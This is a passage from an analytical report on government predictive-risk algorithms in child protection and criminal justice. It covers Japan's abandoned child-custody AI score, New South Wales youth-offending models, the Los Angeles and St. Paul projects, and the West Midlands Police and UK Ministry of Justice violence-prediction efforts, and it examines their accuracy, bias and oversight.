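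The login records show that the system did not cause the original decision, but not whether the 39% reassured anyone during the following year. The center's director said the number had matched experts' impression of the case, and it stayed the same for more than a year because staff had no new information to enter. In its March 2024 report, the review committee mentioned AI only twice and recommended using it more. The prefecture then told staff to be sure to check the AI's assessment. The center's older policy of acting even without certainty seems more relevant to the girl's case, because staff had left her at home when they could not tell what had caused her bruises.

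### Japan's national custody score

While Mie was using its system, the national government was building a separate one. Before committing the money, officials consulted Mie and other local governments. In *児童虐待におけるAIの活用等について*, Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省, 2022) hoped that AI would help inexperienced staff in particular. It also listed the known problems, including poor data, cost and a gap between the AI's judgments and the instincts of veteran staff.

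The government spent about one billion yen from fiscal 2021 onwards. Kishimoto and Kudo think this covered several years of specifications, design, prototyping and evaluation. The developers trained the model on about 5,000 abuse records. A staff member would answer 91 set questions about a case, such as whether the child had an injury and how the parent behaved. The tool would score the need for temporary custody and the risk of further abuse from 0 to 100. The prototype was nearly complete by March 2024.

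In the following months, child consultation centers in ten local governments tried the tool on 100 past cases, and managers at each center said what they thought of the custody scores:

| Managers' view of the custody score | Cases |
|---|---|
| Too low | 41 |
| Too high | 13 |
| Range too wide to be useful | 8 |
| No such doubt | 38 |

The first three groups add up to 62, so managers disagreed with the tool or found its answer useless in about 60% of cases. This figure was widely reported as an error rate. *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (Sakamaki, 2025), for instance, reported that the tool had been incorrect in about 60% of cases. But the figure does not measure how often the tool misjudged the danger to a child. The managers were also reviewing old cases and may have known how they turned out.

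The result still justified concern. Managers found three times as many scores too low as too high, and some serious cases received very low scores. An inexperienced employee who trusted such a score might leave a child in danger.

People close to the project mostly blamed the questions. Staff could record that a child was injured but not how badly. The list left out important signs such as weight loss, but it was already too long to realistically add more questions. Some experts thought 5,000 records were too few for a problem that differs so much from case to case. The information scientist Ichiro Sato said the government should have checked whether the idea was feasible before building it.

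A December 2020 survey suggests he was right. Nearly all the centers used risk checklists, but only about a tenth of these took steps to keep staff ratings consistent. More than nine in ten of the centers that replied did not analyze their own data. AiCAN conducted the survey for the health ministry, so the government had the findings before development began.

The Children and Families Agency, which had taken over the project, asked outside experts to review the results and commissioned a further study. In December 2024 it announced that it would postpone the release. It judged that few centers would use the tool, that its accuracy was not good enough on its own and that it could lead staff into wrong decisions about children's lives. The press reported the story the following March. Unlike the New Zealand project, which a minister stopped before a live test could begin, the Japanese tool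 was nearly finished when the agency held it back because of how it had performed.

### The 2026 tender

The agency had only postponed the project, although headlines about the wasted billion yen gave the impression that it was over. The agency said it wanted to move from fixed questions to an AI trained on free text, such as case notes. It also obtained money in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget for software that transcribes and summarizes interviews and phone calls, to reduce the time staff spend on records.

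On January 22, 2026, the Children and Families Agency invited bids to put "nationwide unified tools utilizing AI" for child consultation centers on the government's cloud system, along with a new version of a system for sharing information about children who need protection. The agency's *Notice of Procurement (Goods & Services)* (2026) set a bid deadline of March 27 and a contract end date of March 31, 2027.

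The tender notice does not describe what the new tools will do, but they are more likely to be for transcription than for a custody score, because transcription was the most recent use to receive money. The notice's description of a nationwide unified tool could fit either one. *令和５年度 児童虐待防止対策等関係予算案について* (厚生労働省, 2023) used that phrase for the custody score, and the agency used it for the transcription software in its fiscal 2024 budget. A later risk score based on case notes remains possible. The government stopped the version with 91 questions but continued its wider plan for AI in child protection.

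Kishimoto and Kudo recommend that agencies agree beforehand on which results would make them stop a project, and publish their reasons if they stop it. They argue that Japanese officials find this hard because the bureaucracy assumes it does not make mistakes, and cancelling a project can damage the career of whoever runs it.

### Other cancelled systems

Researchers at the Data Justice Lab examined 61 automated systems that public bodies had cancelled (Redden, Brand and colleagues, *Automating Public Services*, 2022). The cases came from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe, according to Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022).

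The reasons for cancelling varied. Whittaker and Taylor, two lawyers who wrote about the study, quote the lab as saying that some systems missed their goals and others led to serious harm. Public controversy ended other systems, including uses of facial recognition in Canada and the United States, according to the University of Southampton's *Governments’ use of automated decision-making systems reflects systemic issues of injustice*. Japan's custody score was cancelled, or at least postponed, because it missed its goals. New Zealand's study does not fit any of these reasons well, because the minister stopped it before it could fail or cause harm, and the controversy came afterwards.

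A collection of known cancellations cannot show how often governments cancel such systems. It also tends to miss prototypes that agencies drop quietly, as New Zealand's ministry might have done if Tolley had not released her notes.

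## Predicting which children will offend

Child-protection models predict harm to a child. Some governments have used much the same records to predict whether the child will break the law, usually to offer help before that happens. In December 2025, government researchers in New South Wales, Australia, published a large test of the idea. Their models missed most of the children who went on to offend, and the model for newborns flagged almost only Aboriginal children. Los Angeles County had already tried a simpler tool on real cases, and St. Paul, Minnesota, had dropped its plan after parents objected. The British government is now considering such models for England and Wales.

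### The New South Wales models

The New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research (BOCSAR) followed 259,160 people born in the state between 1998 and 2000. Its paper, *Predicting first criminal justice contact before age 18 using a large linked administrative dataset*, used 415 variables built from the records of seven government agencies, which cover policing, justice, health, education, child protection, housing and revenue. Many of the variables described the parents. The records carried no names, so nobody could act on a prediction.

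The target variable was a child's first contact with the criminal justice system before age 18, meaning a formal caution, a referral to a youth justice conference or an offense proved in court. About 5.1% of the group had such a contact. Like removals from home in Allegheny County, this variable partly measures what officials do, because a child who offends but isn't caught has no contact.

The researchers trained 18 models, one for each age from birth to 17. The model for age 12, for example, used only what agencies knew before a child's 12th birthday and left out children who had already had contact. Each model was a long series of small decision trees, with each new tree trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

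They trained the models on the oldest 80% of the group and tested them on the youngest 20%. This is a stricter test than holding back a random fifth, because it applies the models to children born later, as an agency would. But the test children were born only months after the last of the training children. An agency that wanted to score newborns today would have to train its model on people born at least 18 years ago, when schools and police may have behaved differently. A silent test of the newborn model would take another 18 years.

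The models had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.83, similar to the child-protection models in New Zealand and Allegheny County. For most ages they flagged between 1% and 2% of children, and 32% to 55% of those flags were correct. The model for newborns flagged 11% of the children who would later have contact, and the model for age 12 flagged 21%. After age 14 the models flagged very few of the remaining future offenders.

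### What happens to 10,000 children

According to the study, about 4,130 of the children born in the state each year would go on to have contact. The newborn model would flag about 950 children, 454 of them correctly. The study included roughly 86,400 people from each birth year, which gives the first column below.

The study is less exact about Aboriginal children. About 26% of them had contact before 18, and the models flagged roughly 20% to 30% of them. The second column assumes that 25% were flagged. More than 99% of the newborns the model flagged were Aboriginal, so its precision for Aboriginal newborns must be almost the same as its overall precision, 48%.

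| At birth, per 10,000 children | All children | Aboriginal children (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Later have contact | 478 | 2,600 |
| Flagged | 110 | 2,500 |
| Flagged correctly | 53 | 1,200 |
| Flagged wrongly | 57 | 1,300 |
| Missed | 425 | 1,400 |

The newborn model flagged about 18% of Aboriginal babies who would never have contact with the justice system, but almost none of the non-Aboriginal babies who would never have contact. Judging by the same figures, roughly three-quarters of the children who later had contact were not Aboriginal, and the model missed almost all of them. An agency that used the model to allocate places on a support program would give nearly every place to Aboriginal families and leave out most of the children it was trying to reach.

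The models' overall accuracy of about 95% doesn't reflect any of this. The model in the first column classifies 9,518 children correctly, fewer than the 9,522 it would get right by flagging nobody. BOCSAR reports that accuracy was as much as 22% lower for Aboriginal children and warns that the overall figure "may be misleading as a justification" for using the models.

The gap in accuracy understates the problem. In the second column, the model is correct for 73% of Aboriginal children, but flagging none of them would be correct for 74%. Accuracy is lower for this group mainly because more of them have contact, which would be true under almost any model. Missed cases make up about half of the errors on these estimates, although BOCSAR attributes the gap to the larger number of wrong flags. Wrong flags still matter more, because a missed child is no worse off than if the model did not exist.

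Checking precision would not have exposed the difference either, because the researchers found that precision was broadly similar for Aboriginal and other children at most ages. The groups differed in how many children the models flagged.

Part of the reason is that the researchers gave the models each child's Aboriginal status, which was the most influential input in the newborn model. On average, being Aboriginal raised the predicted chance of contact by about nine percentage points, and being a boy raised it by about five. Amsterdam and Allegheny County left nationality and race out of their models. Leaving out Aboriginal status might not change much here, because the newborn model also relied on how long the mother had lived in Aboriginal public housing and which health district she lived in.

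The important inputs changed as the children grew up, and by age 15 nearly all of them concerned school suspensions. Using suspensions instead of a child's ancestry may still be unfair, because schools differ in whom they suspend and the researchers warn that bias against Aboriginal pupils may affect those decisions. Government files also contain little about things that protect a child, such as support from relatives or ties to a community.

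An agency could rank Aboriginal and other children separately and flag the same share of each group. The researchers mention such a correction but say it is hard to know how well a corrected model would perform. They consider the current error rates clearly unacceptable for decisions such as bail. They are more open to using the models to screen for children who might need support, provided that the agency publishes its methods and test results.

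### High risk and likely benefit

An agency could not decide whom to help from a list of future offenders alone, even a perfectly accurate one. The New South Wales researchers point out that the children at highest risk are not always the ones who would gain most from a program, because the benefit also depends on whether the program suits them and whether they respond to it.

Suppose a mentoring program has 100 places (the numbers here are invented). Among the 100 children at highest risk, 50 will offend without help and 45 with it, perhaps because their problems are too severe for a weekly meeting with a mentor to make much difference. Among 100 children at moderate risk, 20 will offend without help and 10 with it. Giving the places to the moderate-risk group prevents 10 children from offending instead of 5, but selecting children by predicted risk would give the places to the highest-risk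 group.

An agency cannot measure this difference from past records of who offended. It would have to offer the program to some children at each level of risk, preferably chosen at random, and compare them with similar children who were not offered it.

### The Los Angeles pilot

Unlike New South Wales, Los Angeles County's child welfare department used its predictions. In late 2012 it began a delinquency prevention pilot in four of its offices, for children aged 10 to 17 who were already under its supervision. The National Council on Crime and Delinquency, a nonprofit research organization, developed the tool. Software checked the department's case files against a list of ten risk factors, such as past abuse and drug use. When a child matched the high-risk pattern, the software alerted the caseworker, who was supposed to arrange extra counseling, mentoring or other services.

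An alert might also lead a caseworker to an ordinary problem. Shay Bilchik of Georgetown University, whose center helped with the evaluation, told the magazine Pacific Standard that some foster carers would not let a child stay for lacrosse or choir practice because their contracts covered only the normal school day. A caseworker who asked about this could change the contract.

The pilot ended in 2014, and the council published its evaluation around the start of 2016. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This L.A. County program may have kept some at-risk youths…* (2016), 9% of a group who got no extra help were arrested within six months of being flagged, compared with 7% of a group in which some got help and none of a third group, for which staff had carried out the program more fully. The groups had 83, 77 and 70 members, according to Pacific Standard's *Should Los Angeles County Predict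 Which Children Will Become Criminals?* The percentages fit seven arrests in the group of 77 and six in the group of 83.

Chance is unlikely to explain why the third group had no arrests. If the groups had been alike, all 13 arrests would have fallen in the first two less than 1% of the time. But the groups came from different periods between October 2012 and May 2014, and the department reorganized in between. Anything else that changed over those months, in the children or in local policing, could also have affected the number of arrests.

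The evaluators also did not know what help the children had received. Overloaded social workers had trouble getting information from schools and other agencies, and often nobody recorded which services a child had used. The council said it could not credit the program with the lower arrest rate, because it could not tell whether the third group's services had been different or better. It had designed the tool itself, and it still recommended continuing the project. Its chief executive was generous in telling the Los Angeles Times that the project "certainly demonstrates the significant potential" of the approach.

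The council also sold the county its case-monitoring software for just under $105,000 a year. Its spokeswoman told Pacific Standard that this was no conflict of interest, because the council did not provide the services to the children. But an evaluator that built the tool has a reason to want it to work, whether or not it also provides the services.

Fewer than one in ten of the flagged children who got no extra help were arrested in the following six months. Others may have been arrested later, but a caseworker who took an alert to mean that a child would soon commit a crime would usually have been wrong.

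In January 2016 a senior official said the department was interested in relaunching an expanded version of the pilot. The department would first need data-sharing agreements with the probation department and others, newly trained social workers and possibly a dedicated unit.

### The agreement St. Paul dissolved

The same council was to build the model for St. Paul. In spring 2018 the city, its school district, surrounding Ramsey County and a neighboring school district agreed to set up a joint board to oversee the sharing of their data. The council would use the data to identify which factors predicted success at school and involvement with the juvenile justice system, and would build a platform for local agencies to find children and intervene. All four governing bodies approved the agreement unanimously, according to the Star Tribune's *Ramsey County's big data plans come under fire as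 profiling* (2019).

Laura LaBlanc, a local resident, had tried to get the school board to delay its vote. She then helped organize the Coalition to Stop the Cradle to Prison Algorithm, which says it brought together more than 20 organizations and 35 other residents (Coalition to Stop the Cradle to Prison Algorithm, 2019). Marika Pfefferkorn, one of its founders, said that talking about a pipeline from the juvenile system to prison got the point across better than the phrase "joint powers agreement", according to the Daily Mining Gazette's *Activist speaks about success in fighting algorithm* (2019). Parents recorded short talks describing the data sharing in their own words and posted them on social media.

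The coalition objected mainly to the records, which could have included suspensions, attendance, encounters with police and a family's history with child protection. *When Data Is Misused*, published by Minnesota Women's Press, reports that in 2017 the state's human rights department identified 43 school districts that suspended students of color in a discriminatory way. The coalition argued that a score based on such records would mark Black and Native American children as future criminals because adults had already treated them unfairly.

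The officials wanted to reduce the same racial disparities. County Attorney John Choi, whose office led the project, called it a "moral imperative" to connect young people with services before they got into trouble. But Anne Barry, the public health director who ran the listening sessions, came to agree with the critics about prediction and planned to recommend dropping it. She also said it was hard to see any connection between the agreement and what residents had said at an event before the votes.

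On January 28, 2019, the mayor, the school superintendent and the chair of the county board announced that they were dissolving the agreement (Star Tribune, *St. Paul area leaders nix data-sharing agreement*, 2019). The joint board had not yet met at the start of that month. Officials promised to keep working together and to hold more public meetings. Mayor Melvin Carter said at the news conference that race, ethnicity and zip code already predicted "with an alarming degree of accuracy" which children would fall through the cracks (CBS News, *St. Paul Partnership To Help At-Risk Youth Dissolved…*). If he was right, a model would have added little to what the city already knew about where to send help.

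Residents had no formal power to refuse the scheme, so they had to persuade the officials who did. They also had no test results to cite, because nobody had built the model. The New South Wales models for older children later showed that the residents' concern about suspensions was well founded, but no one knows how the St. Paul model would have performed. Dissolving the agreement also removed the framework for coordinating services, which might have been useful even without prediction.

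Planners might have learned of the objections sooner by asking whether people wanted a model at all. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, put that question to 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents whom child protection agencies had investigated. Most opposed the current risk models. Some suggested using data to evaluate the agencies themselves, or to advise teachers and doctors when a report to the authorities was unnecessary. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and a parents' organization, and few participants had grown up in foster care, so the group cannot represent everyone the system affects.

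### The plans for England and Wales

The British government has not yet announced a predictive model. *Cutting Youth Crime. Changing Young Lives* (2026), the Ministry of Justice's white paper on youth justice, published in May, says the government will explore how machine learning could support early intervention by showing practitioners where help might work best. It acknowledges the risks of stigma, bias and needless criminalization. A new innovation fund of at least £1.5 million over two years might pay for trials of such tools from 2027.

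In a written answer that March (Parallel Parliament, *Crime Prevention*, 2026), the youth justice minister, Jake Richards, said the work would probably draw on records from schools, health services, social care and the youth justice system. He promised data protection impact assessments and ruled out automated decisions about individual children. Ruling out automated decisions is a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because officials also made the final decisions about people flagged by the Dutch childcare benefits model and Allegheny County's tool. The European Union bans some kinds of crime prediction, but its law does not govern public services in England and Wales.

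The main new safeguard is an advisory panel. Under its terms of reference, the Ministry of Justice's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice Advisory Panel* (2026), the panel will "suggest and review proposals" for using machine learning on children's data. It considers whether a tool is accurate, fair, lawful, practical and in the child's long-term interests. Richards himself chairs it, and the other core members are two ministry officials and the head of the Youth Justice Board, the public body that helps local services improve. The panel should meet every three months, and members may not share non-public information.

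The terms of reference state that the panel is advisory and makes no formal decisions, so it cannot stop a project. The minister who receives its advice also runs its meetings. The terms do not require local councils to bring their own tools to the panel, although the white paper says many are already exploring better ways to use data to identify risk. The confidentiality rule may help members speak frankly about early ideas, but it also means a member who thinks a project is dangerous could not publish the unreleased test results that show why.

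In June, the Ministry of Justice's *Members appointed to the Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice Advisory Panel* (2026) named nine outside volunteers. Most are academics in law, criminology or related fields, and one is a security analyst at a bank. Another is a regional head at the Youth Justice Board, which is a partner in the government's plans and so not very independent of them.

The panel first met in late June, and the ministry summarized the discussion in August without naming the speakers (Ministry of Justice, *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice*, 2026). Members warned that describing children in terms of "risk" could contribute to criminalizing them, and preferred to speak of needs and strengths. They pointed out that children change quickly, especially between 11 and 15, so early records may be a poor guide. They wanted simple models that families could understand, and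 asked for caseworkers, children and parents to help design them. Some also questioned whether services would have enough staff to respond to a model's results, the problem Los Angeles had.

This is sensible advice, but the summary does not specify what result should end the work. The ministry promised an update at the panel's next meeting, due in autumn 2026. No public account of that meeting seems to have appeared by early December.

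### Early help and the harm of a label

The argument for acting early begins with the histories of people who offend. In his foreword to the white paper, the justice secretary, David Lammy, writes that about 80% of prolific adult offenders first entered the justice system as children. LAist's *A pipeline to juvenile detention* describes a study of 387 young people who left detention camps or other probation settings in Los Angeles County in 2015, which found that 83% had earlier been the subject of a report to child protection. If services had helped these families when the first report was made, some of the later crimes might not have happened.

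These percentages describe children who have already offended, but an agency has to predict which children will. For example, a district might have 10,000 children, of whom 2,500 are at some time the subject of a report and 100 end up in detention. If 83 of those 100 had a report, then only 83 of the 2,500 children with reports, or about 3%, went on to detention. A report can therefore be very common among offenders and still be a weak predictor of whether a particular child will offend.

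There is some weak evidence that early help works. The British government runs a program called Turnaround for children on the verge of entering the justice system. By December 2024, 7% of those who had completed it had later received a caution or sentence, according to the UK Government's *Youth justice overhaul to keep streets safer*. The announcement gives no figure for similar children who did not take part, and children who complete a program are probably easier to help than those who drop out. Turnaround could be very effective, or most of these children might have stayed out of trouble anyway.

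The white paper also cites the murder of three children in Southport by a 17-year-old as a warning against acting too late. Several agencies already knew about him, so his case supports sharing information better and responding faster to known danger more than it supports a model that searches for children nobody has noticed.

The argument against prediction is that the label itself can harm the child. A teacher who knows a pupil has a high score may send him out of class for something she would overlook in another child. Police who know the score may stop him more often and so find more offenses. The child may come to see himself as someone who gets into trouble. Each of these would add to his record and make the original prediction look correct. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told Pacific Standard that this kind of data could leak from social services into the courts. Bilchik, who supported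 the Los Angeles pilot, said he too feared labeling but thought the program could guard against it. Its alerts were not part of a child's official record, and the software deleted them soon after the case closed.

The evidence of harm mostly concerns children who have been through the justice system. The Ministry of Justice accepts that there is strong evidence against criminalizing children unnecessarily. In November 2026 the Youth Justice Board said research indicated that having to disclose a childhood record can restrict access to education, according to EconoTimes' *England and Wales Open Consultation on Child Criminal Record Reform*. A criminal record is more public than a score on a caseworker's screen, so a score may do much less harm. The harm probably depends on who can see the score.

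When half the flags are wrong, the harm from the label can outweigh the benefit of the support. The newborn model in the table above flags 2,500 Aboriginal children, 1,200 of them correctly. If support kept a tenth of those 1,200 out of trouble, 120 fewer children would offend. But if the label drew a tenth of the other 1,300 into the justice system, 130 more would have contact with it, and the program would have made things slightly worse. If the label did no harm, the same support would be well worth offering.

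Neither rate is known for a score of this kind. A randomized trial like Northampton County's could measure their combined effect. The British innovation fund is meant for thorough tests of new methods and could pay for a small trial, if the ministry decides to include prediction.

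## Violence prediction in England: a police ethics committee and a "research only" project

Two government-funded projects in England have tried to predict which people already known to the authorities will commit serious violence. West Midlands Police led the first, with money from the Home Office, the interior ministry. In July 2020, a local ethics committee that had reviewed the model in public advised rejecting it. The Ministry of Justice ran the second project as research. That project drew little public attention until April 2025, when campaigners published documents they had obtained through freedom of information requests.

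Neither model reached deployment. The police model's developers found that its impressive results depended on a coding error, and more than four in five of the ministry model's flags were wrong. The ministry's researchers still recommended using some of their findings in future risk tools. Critics doubt that the project was ever only research.

### A model for the first gun or knife offense

The police model was part of the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a program to build data tools for forces across the country to share. In November 2019 the NDAS team told the force's ethics committee that the Most Serious Violence model was nearly ready for operational use, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019). The commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, publishes the committee's papers.

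The Home Office had asked for new insights into serious violence. The team turned this request into the task of predicting which individuals in police records, with no serious violence so far, would be charged within 24 months with a first such offense involving a gun or knife. If the police knew who these people were, they and their partners in health and education could intervene before anyone was hurt.

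The model drew on crime reports, intelligence reports, custody records and files on organized crime. Some inputs were counts, such as how often someone had committed an offense, been a victim or appeared in an intelligence report. Others measured how strongly the text of police reports suggested guns or knives, and how closely a person was connected to people charged with serious violence. The team left out ethnicity, gender and location, but the counts would still reflect any habit of stopping or reporting on some groups more than others.

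The developers chose a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. They trained it on records from before 2014 and tested it on those from 2015 and 2016. They reported that 54% of the people it flagged in the West Midlands, and 74% of those it flagged in West Yorkshire, went on to commit the predicted offense.

These figures should have looked surprising. The team later put the base rate for all serious violence, including repeat offenses, at 1.9% of about 400,000 people. The rate for a first offense with a gun or knife must have been lower, so a precision of 54% was at least 28 times better than random selection. A model might achieve that for a short list from the top of its ranking, but such a high figure should also prompt someone to check the code. The submission to the committee reported the precision without a base rate or recall.

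The team argued that the wrong flags were justified because nobody can predict crime with full accuracy. It also thought that inaccurate forecasts would have "minimal impact on individual rights", since officers would treat a score as one source of information among several and the main harm would be wasted effort. That seems to understate the risk, because the label could change how officers treat a teenager even if no one acts on the score alone.

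### The coding flaw and the new target

The developers found the error themselves. An internal reviewer had earlier recommended several technical changes to the model, but none concerned a mistake in the code. The committee worked from written submissions and presentations, so its members had little chance of finding one.

The ethics committee learned in spring 2020 that the model was faulty. One member called the news a "stark reminder" that a faulty model could lead to sanctions against people when there was no reasonable basis to suspect them, but gave the team credit for checking its own work. Another asked why the team was already looking for a different prediction target before working out why the first had failed. The team responded to the members' comments that May (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee*, 2020). The committee asked for more information and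 advised the team to consider whether police data could support this kind of prediction at all.

The team presented a redesigned model in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to the WMP Ethics Committee July 2020* (2020). The team withdrew the figures of 54 and 74, said the true precision was "significantly lower", and compared five versions of the target. Requiring a first offense, a weapon, and specifically a gun or knife had each made the event rarer and harder to predict. The version with the best precision dropped all three conditions, so the model would now predict any offense of most serious violence, including a repeat offense. Its precision was still lower than the team had originally claimed.

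The change also undermined the model's original purpose, which was to find people before they became violent. The team acknowledged that many of the people with the highest scores in the second version had already had a lot of contact with the police, who had often tried to prevent them from committing further violence.

Besides a list of 100 people at high risk, the team proposed a larger group at "elevated risk". In its example, the model would flag 2,000 people, of whom at least 600 would commit serious violence within two years. By the team's base rate, about 7,600 of the 400,000 people would commit such violence in that time. The longer list could therefore wrongly include up to 1,400 people and still miss around nine in ten of the offenders.

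Nobody in the larger group would face police intervention because of the score alone. Officers would act only if the force had also picked the person by its usual methods. To show how this might work, the team used old records to imitate the selection process of Project Guardian, the force's program against knife crime among young people. The last row of this table follows from the other two:

| | People | Serious violence within two years | Serious violence with a knife |
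|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by Guardian's method | 65 | 24 (37%) | 8 (12%) |
| Also flagged by the model | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |
| Not flagged by the model | 36 | 11 (31%) | 2 (6%) |

The team took this as an early sign that the model could improve existing decisions, but called the results preliminary and said the model was not ready for use. The difference between 45% and 31% could easily arise by chance in groups this small, and a force that concentrated on the overlap would miss 11 of the 24 people who became violent.

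### The committee's vote

The committee could not stop the project. Under the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), it usually advised the chief constable, and a project needed the commissioner's consent only if it was not purely operational. Members could advise approval with minor or major amendments, advise rejection, or ask for more information.

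On July 1, 2020, the ethics committee voted unanimously to advise rejecting the project. According to the minutes (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Ethics Committee*, 2020), members did not know how the model would improve on current decisions or why the team considered its precision good enough. They also wanted detailed safeguards against harming young people through coercive or disproportionate policing. They had raised these concerns more than once. One member felt that the project was "being pushed forward no matter what", and several others agreed. The NDAS representative replied that the project would not go ahead without the committee's consideration.

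At the same meeting, the members advised approving two other tools that used police data, one for finding cases of modern slavery, with minor amendments, and one for mapping organized exploitation, with major amendments. They also praised the force's own analysts for dropping an attempt to predict violence from reports of community tension after finding that the data could not support it.

By November 2021 the model was on hold "due to the inclusion of predictive analytics", according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2021). The vote was only advisory, but it probably contributed to that decision, since it would have been awkward for the force to deploy a model that its own advisers had unanimously and publicly recommended against.

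The NDAS team then proposed a violent crime dashboard that would make no predictions but would still sort people into categories. People with a recent violent offense would go into a "high harm" group if they were in the top 10% on a measure that gave more weight to serious and recent offenses. Another category covered people whom police had never suspected of violence but who had been a suspect or offender in some other crime and were directly connected to someone recently involved in violence. Someone once caught stealing with a friend could be placed in it if the friend later became a suspect in a stabbing. Officers would be using recorded events, which are easier to check and explain than a forecast. But a category like this helps prevent violence only if the people in it are more likely than others to become violent, so the committee's questions about what police would do with the names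 still applied.

The committee still exists as the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel and is still advisory. Its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes an algorithm that estimates whether people involved in stalking cases will commit or suffer serious crime. Members worried about high numbers of false positives and false negatives and asked to see the algorithm again after further development.

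*Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)*, a study of the committee's influence, notes that the committee has met at least quarterly since 2019 and that its papers and minutes are public. This openness was useful in 2025, when someone asked West Midlands Police for a list of its AI projects and the force could point to the ethics papers already online.

### The homicide prediction project

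According to *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025), the Ministry of Justice's project began in 2021, when the prime minister asked whether better data sharing between the police and the probation service could help predict who would go on to commit serious violence. The probation service supervises offenders in the community, and its staff were already using a statistical score for this, so the ministry was looking to improve a kind of tool it had already deployed. Such scores inform reports to courts, the choice of rehabilitation programs and the allocation of cases.

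Work started in January 2023 under the name Homicide Prediction Project. That November, the Ministry of Justice described the project as a "data science pilot" that was "for research purposes only" in its reply to an information request, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023). It said that no direct operational or policy changes would result, that nobody would use the assessments on individuals and that it had no plans to give predictions to the police. According to the same letter, one of the project's aims was to provide evidence for better risk assessment of serious crime.

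In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published this letter and other documents, including the project's data protection impact assessment and a data-sharing agreement with Greater Manchester Police. The Guardian covered them under the headline "UK creating prediction tool to identify people most likely to kill". Statewatch called the project secret and dystopian and demanded that the ministry stop it. It pointed out that the ministry's papers referred to "future operationalisation". It also objected to the use of data on mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability, which officials had expected to have "significant predictive power".

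*Risk of serious violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, which the ministry published on December 16, 2025, corrects some impressions left by the April coverage. The researchers predicted convictions for a wider range of offenses than murder, including attacks that caused serious injury. England and Wales have about 600 homicides a year, but more than 4,600 convictions for homicide or similar violence. Everyone in the study already had at least one conviction, so Statewatch's warning about profiling people "before they've done anything" does not describe this model.

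It is less clear how many people's police records the ministry received. Statewatch reports that the agreement with Greater Manchester Police covered between 100,000 and 500,000 people, among them victims, witnesses and missing people. In the study, data from Greater Manchester and West Midlands Police together covered only about 8% of those scored, or roughly 23,000 people. Setchi and colleagues say the forces shared much less data than expected because of rules on deleting old records. The range in the agreement may have been an estimate from before the transfer, or the ministry may have received a larger file and kept only the people it could match.

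The health data were of little use. No health variable was among the 100 best predictors for men, and the only strong health predictor for women was psychological problems, including depression. The researchers could not tell whether health mattered little or whether the records, often based on offenders' own accounts, were too poor to show its effect.

### How well the ministry's model predicted violence

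The study covered 274,811 people who had a conviction and a full probation risk assessment before January 1, 2015. Setchi and colleagues used what agencies knew on that date and checked who was convicted of serious violence over the next nine years. They started with more than 1,500 variables, built separate 40-variable models for men and women, and set aside 15% of the people for a final test. Their preferred model was an explainable boosting machine, the type Amsterdam had used for Smart Check.

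Of the people the models flagged in the final test, 18% of the men and 4.5% of the women had committed serious violence. The base rates were 4.5% for men and 1.9% for women. Flagged men were therefore four times as likely to have committed serious violence as men chosen at random, and flagged women were a little over twice as likely as women chosen at random.

The researchers did not report recall, but the accuracy, precision and base rates are enough to estimate it:

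| Per 10,000 people (estimates) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Later convicted of serious violence | 450 | 190 |
| Flagged | 310 | 370 |
| Flagged correctly | 56 | 17 |
| Flagged wrongly | 254 | 353 |
| Missed | 394 | 173 |
| Accuracy of the model | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| Accuracy of flagging nobody | 95.5% | 98.1% |

The counts are approximate, and the study's figures for people who were not flagged do not quite match them. Still, the models seem to have flagged about one in eight of the violent men and one in eleven of the violent women. As in New South Wales, flagging nobody would have been more accurate, by two percentage points for men. Setchi and colleagues chose between models using a measure other than accuracy.

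The result for women is especially uncertain. The test included about 3,800 women, so the precision of 4.5% probably depends on half a dozen correct flags. Setchi and colleagues write that a flag on a woman was right about one time in 15, but 4.5% is one in 22. Their figure matches the average of the test result and the higher result on the data used to develop the model. Models tend to perform better on the data used to develop them.

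The nine-year follow-up also makes the model look more useful than it might be in practice. The researchers chose a long period to give more people time to offend, which raises the base rate and usually the precision too. Over the two years that the current probation score covers, fewer of the flagged men would have been convicted, so probation officers would have seen more false alarms.

Newer methods improved predictions only slightly. On the main measure, precision averaged across every possible threshold, random scoring of men would get 0.045. Logistic regression, the conventional method behind the current tool, scored 0.137, and the boosting machine scored 0.139. Data from prisons, such as assaults on staff, made a larger difference. When the researchers removed it, the score fell to 0.133.

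Setchi and colleagues checked for ethnic bias by comparing false positive rates across five ethnic groups. They found no clear differences after adjusting for differences in base rates and in characteristics such as age. This adjustment removes any part of the gap that comes from those differences, so people in one group could still be wrongly flagged more often than people in another. The study does not report a separate rate for each group.

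### What local police data added

The prime minister's original question was about data sharing, but adding the two forces' records to the model did not improve its predictions. Setchi and colleagues think the local data mostly repeated information already in the national criminal records the model used. They had too little local data to rule out a benefit, and they had left out reports of domestic incidents, partly for ethical reasons.

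For men, a separate model built only on local police data performed about as well as the model built on all the data, though with much more uncertainty. There was not enough data to build one for women. The researchers therefore concluded that police forces could develop their own tools for people with convictions, preferably by working together. They suggested that this work might also support research into models for people with no convictions, which is closer to what Statewatch feared.

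Probation officers who spoke to the researchers wanted weekly police updates on arrests, domestic incidents and weapons so that they could adjust their plans for the people they supervised. Some areas already send them this information, and sharing it requires no predictive model.

### Where research ends

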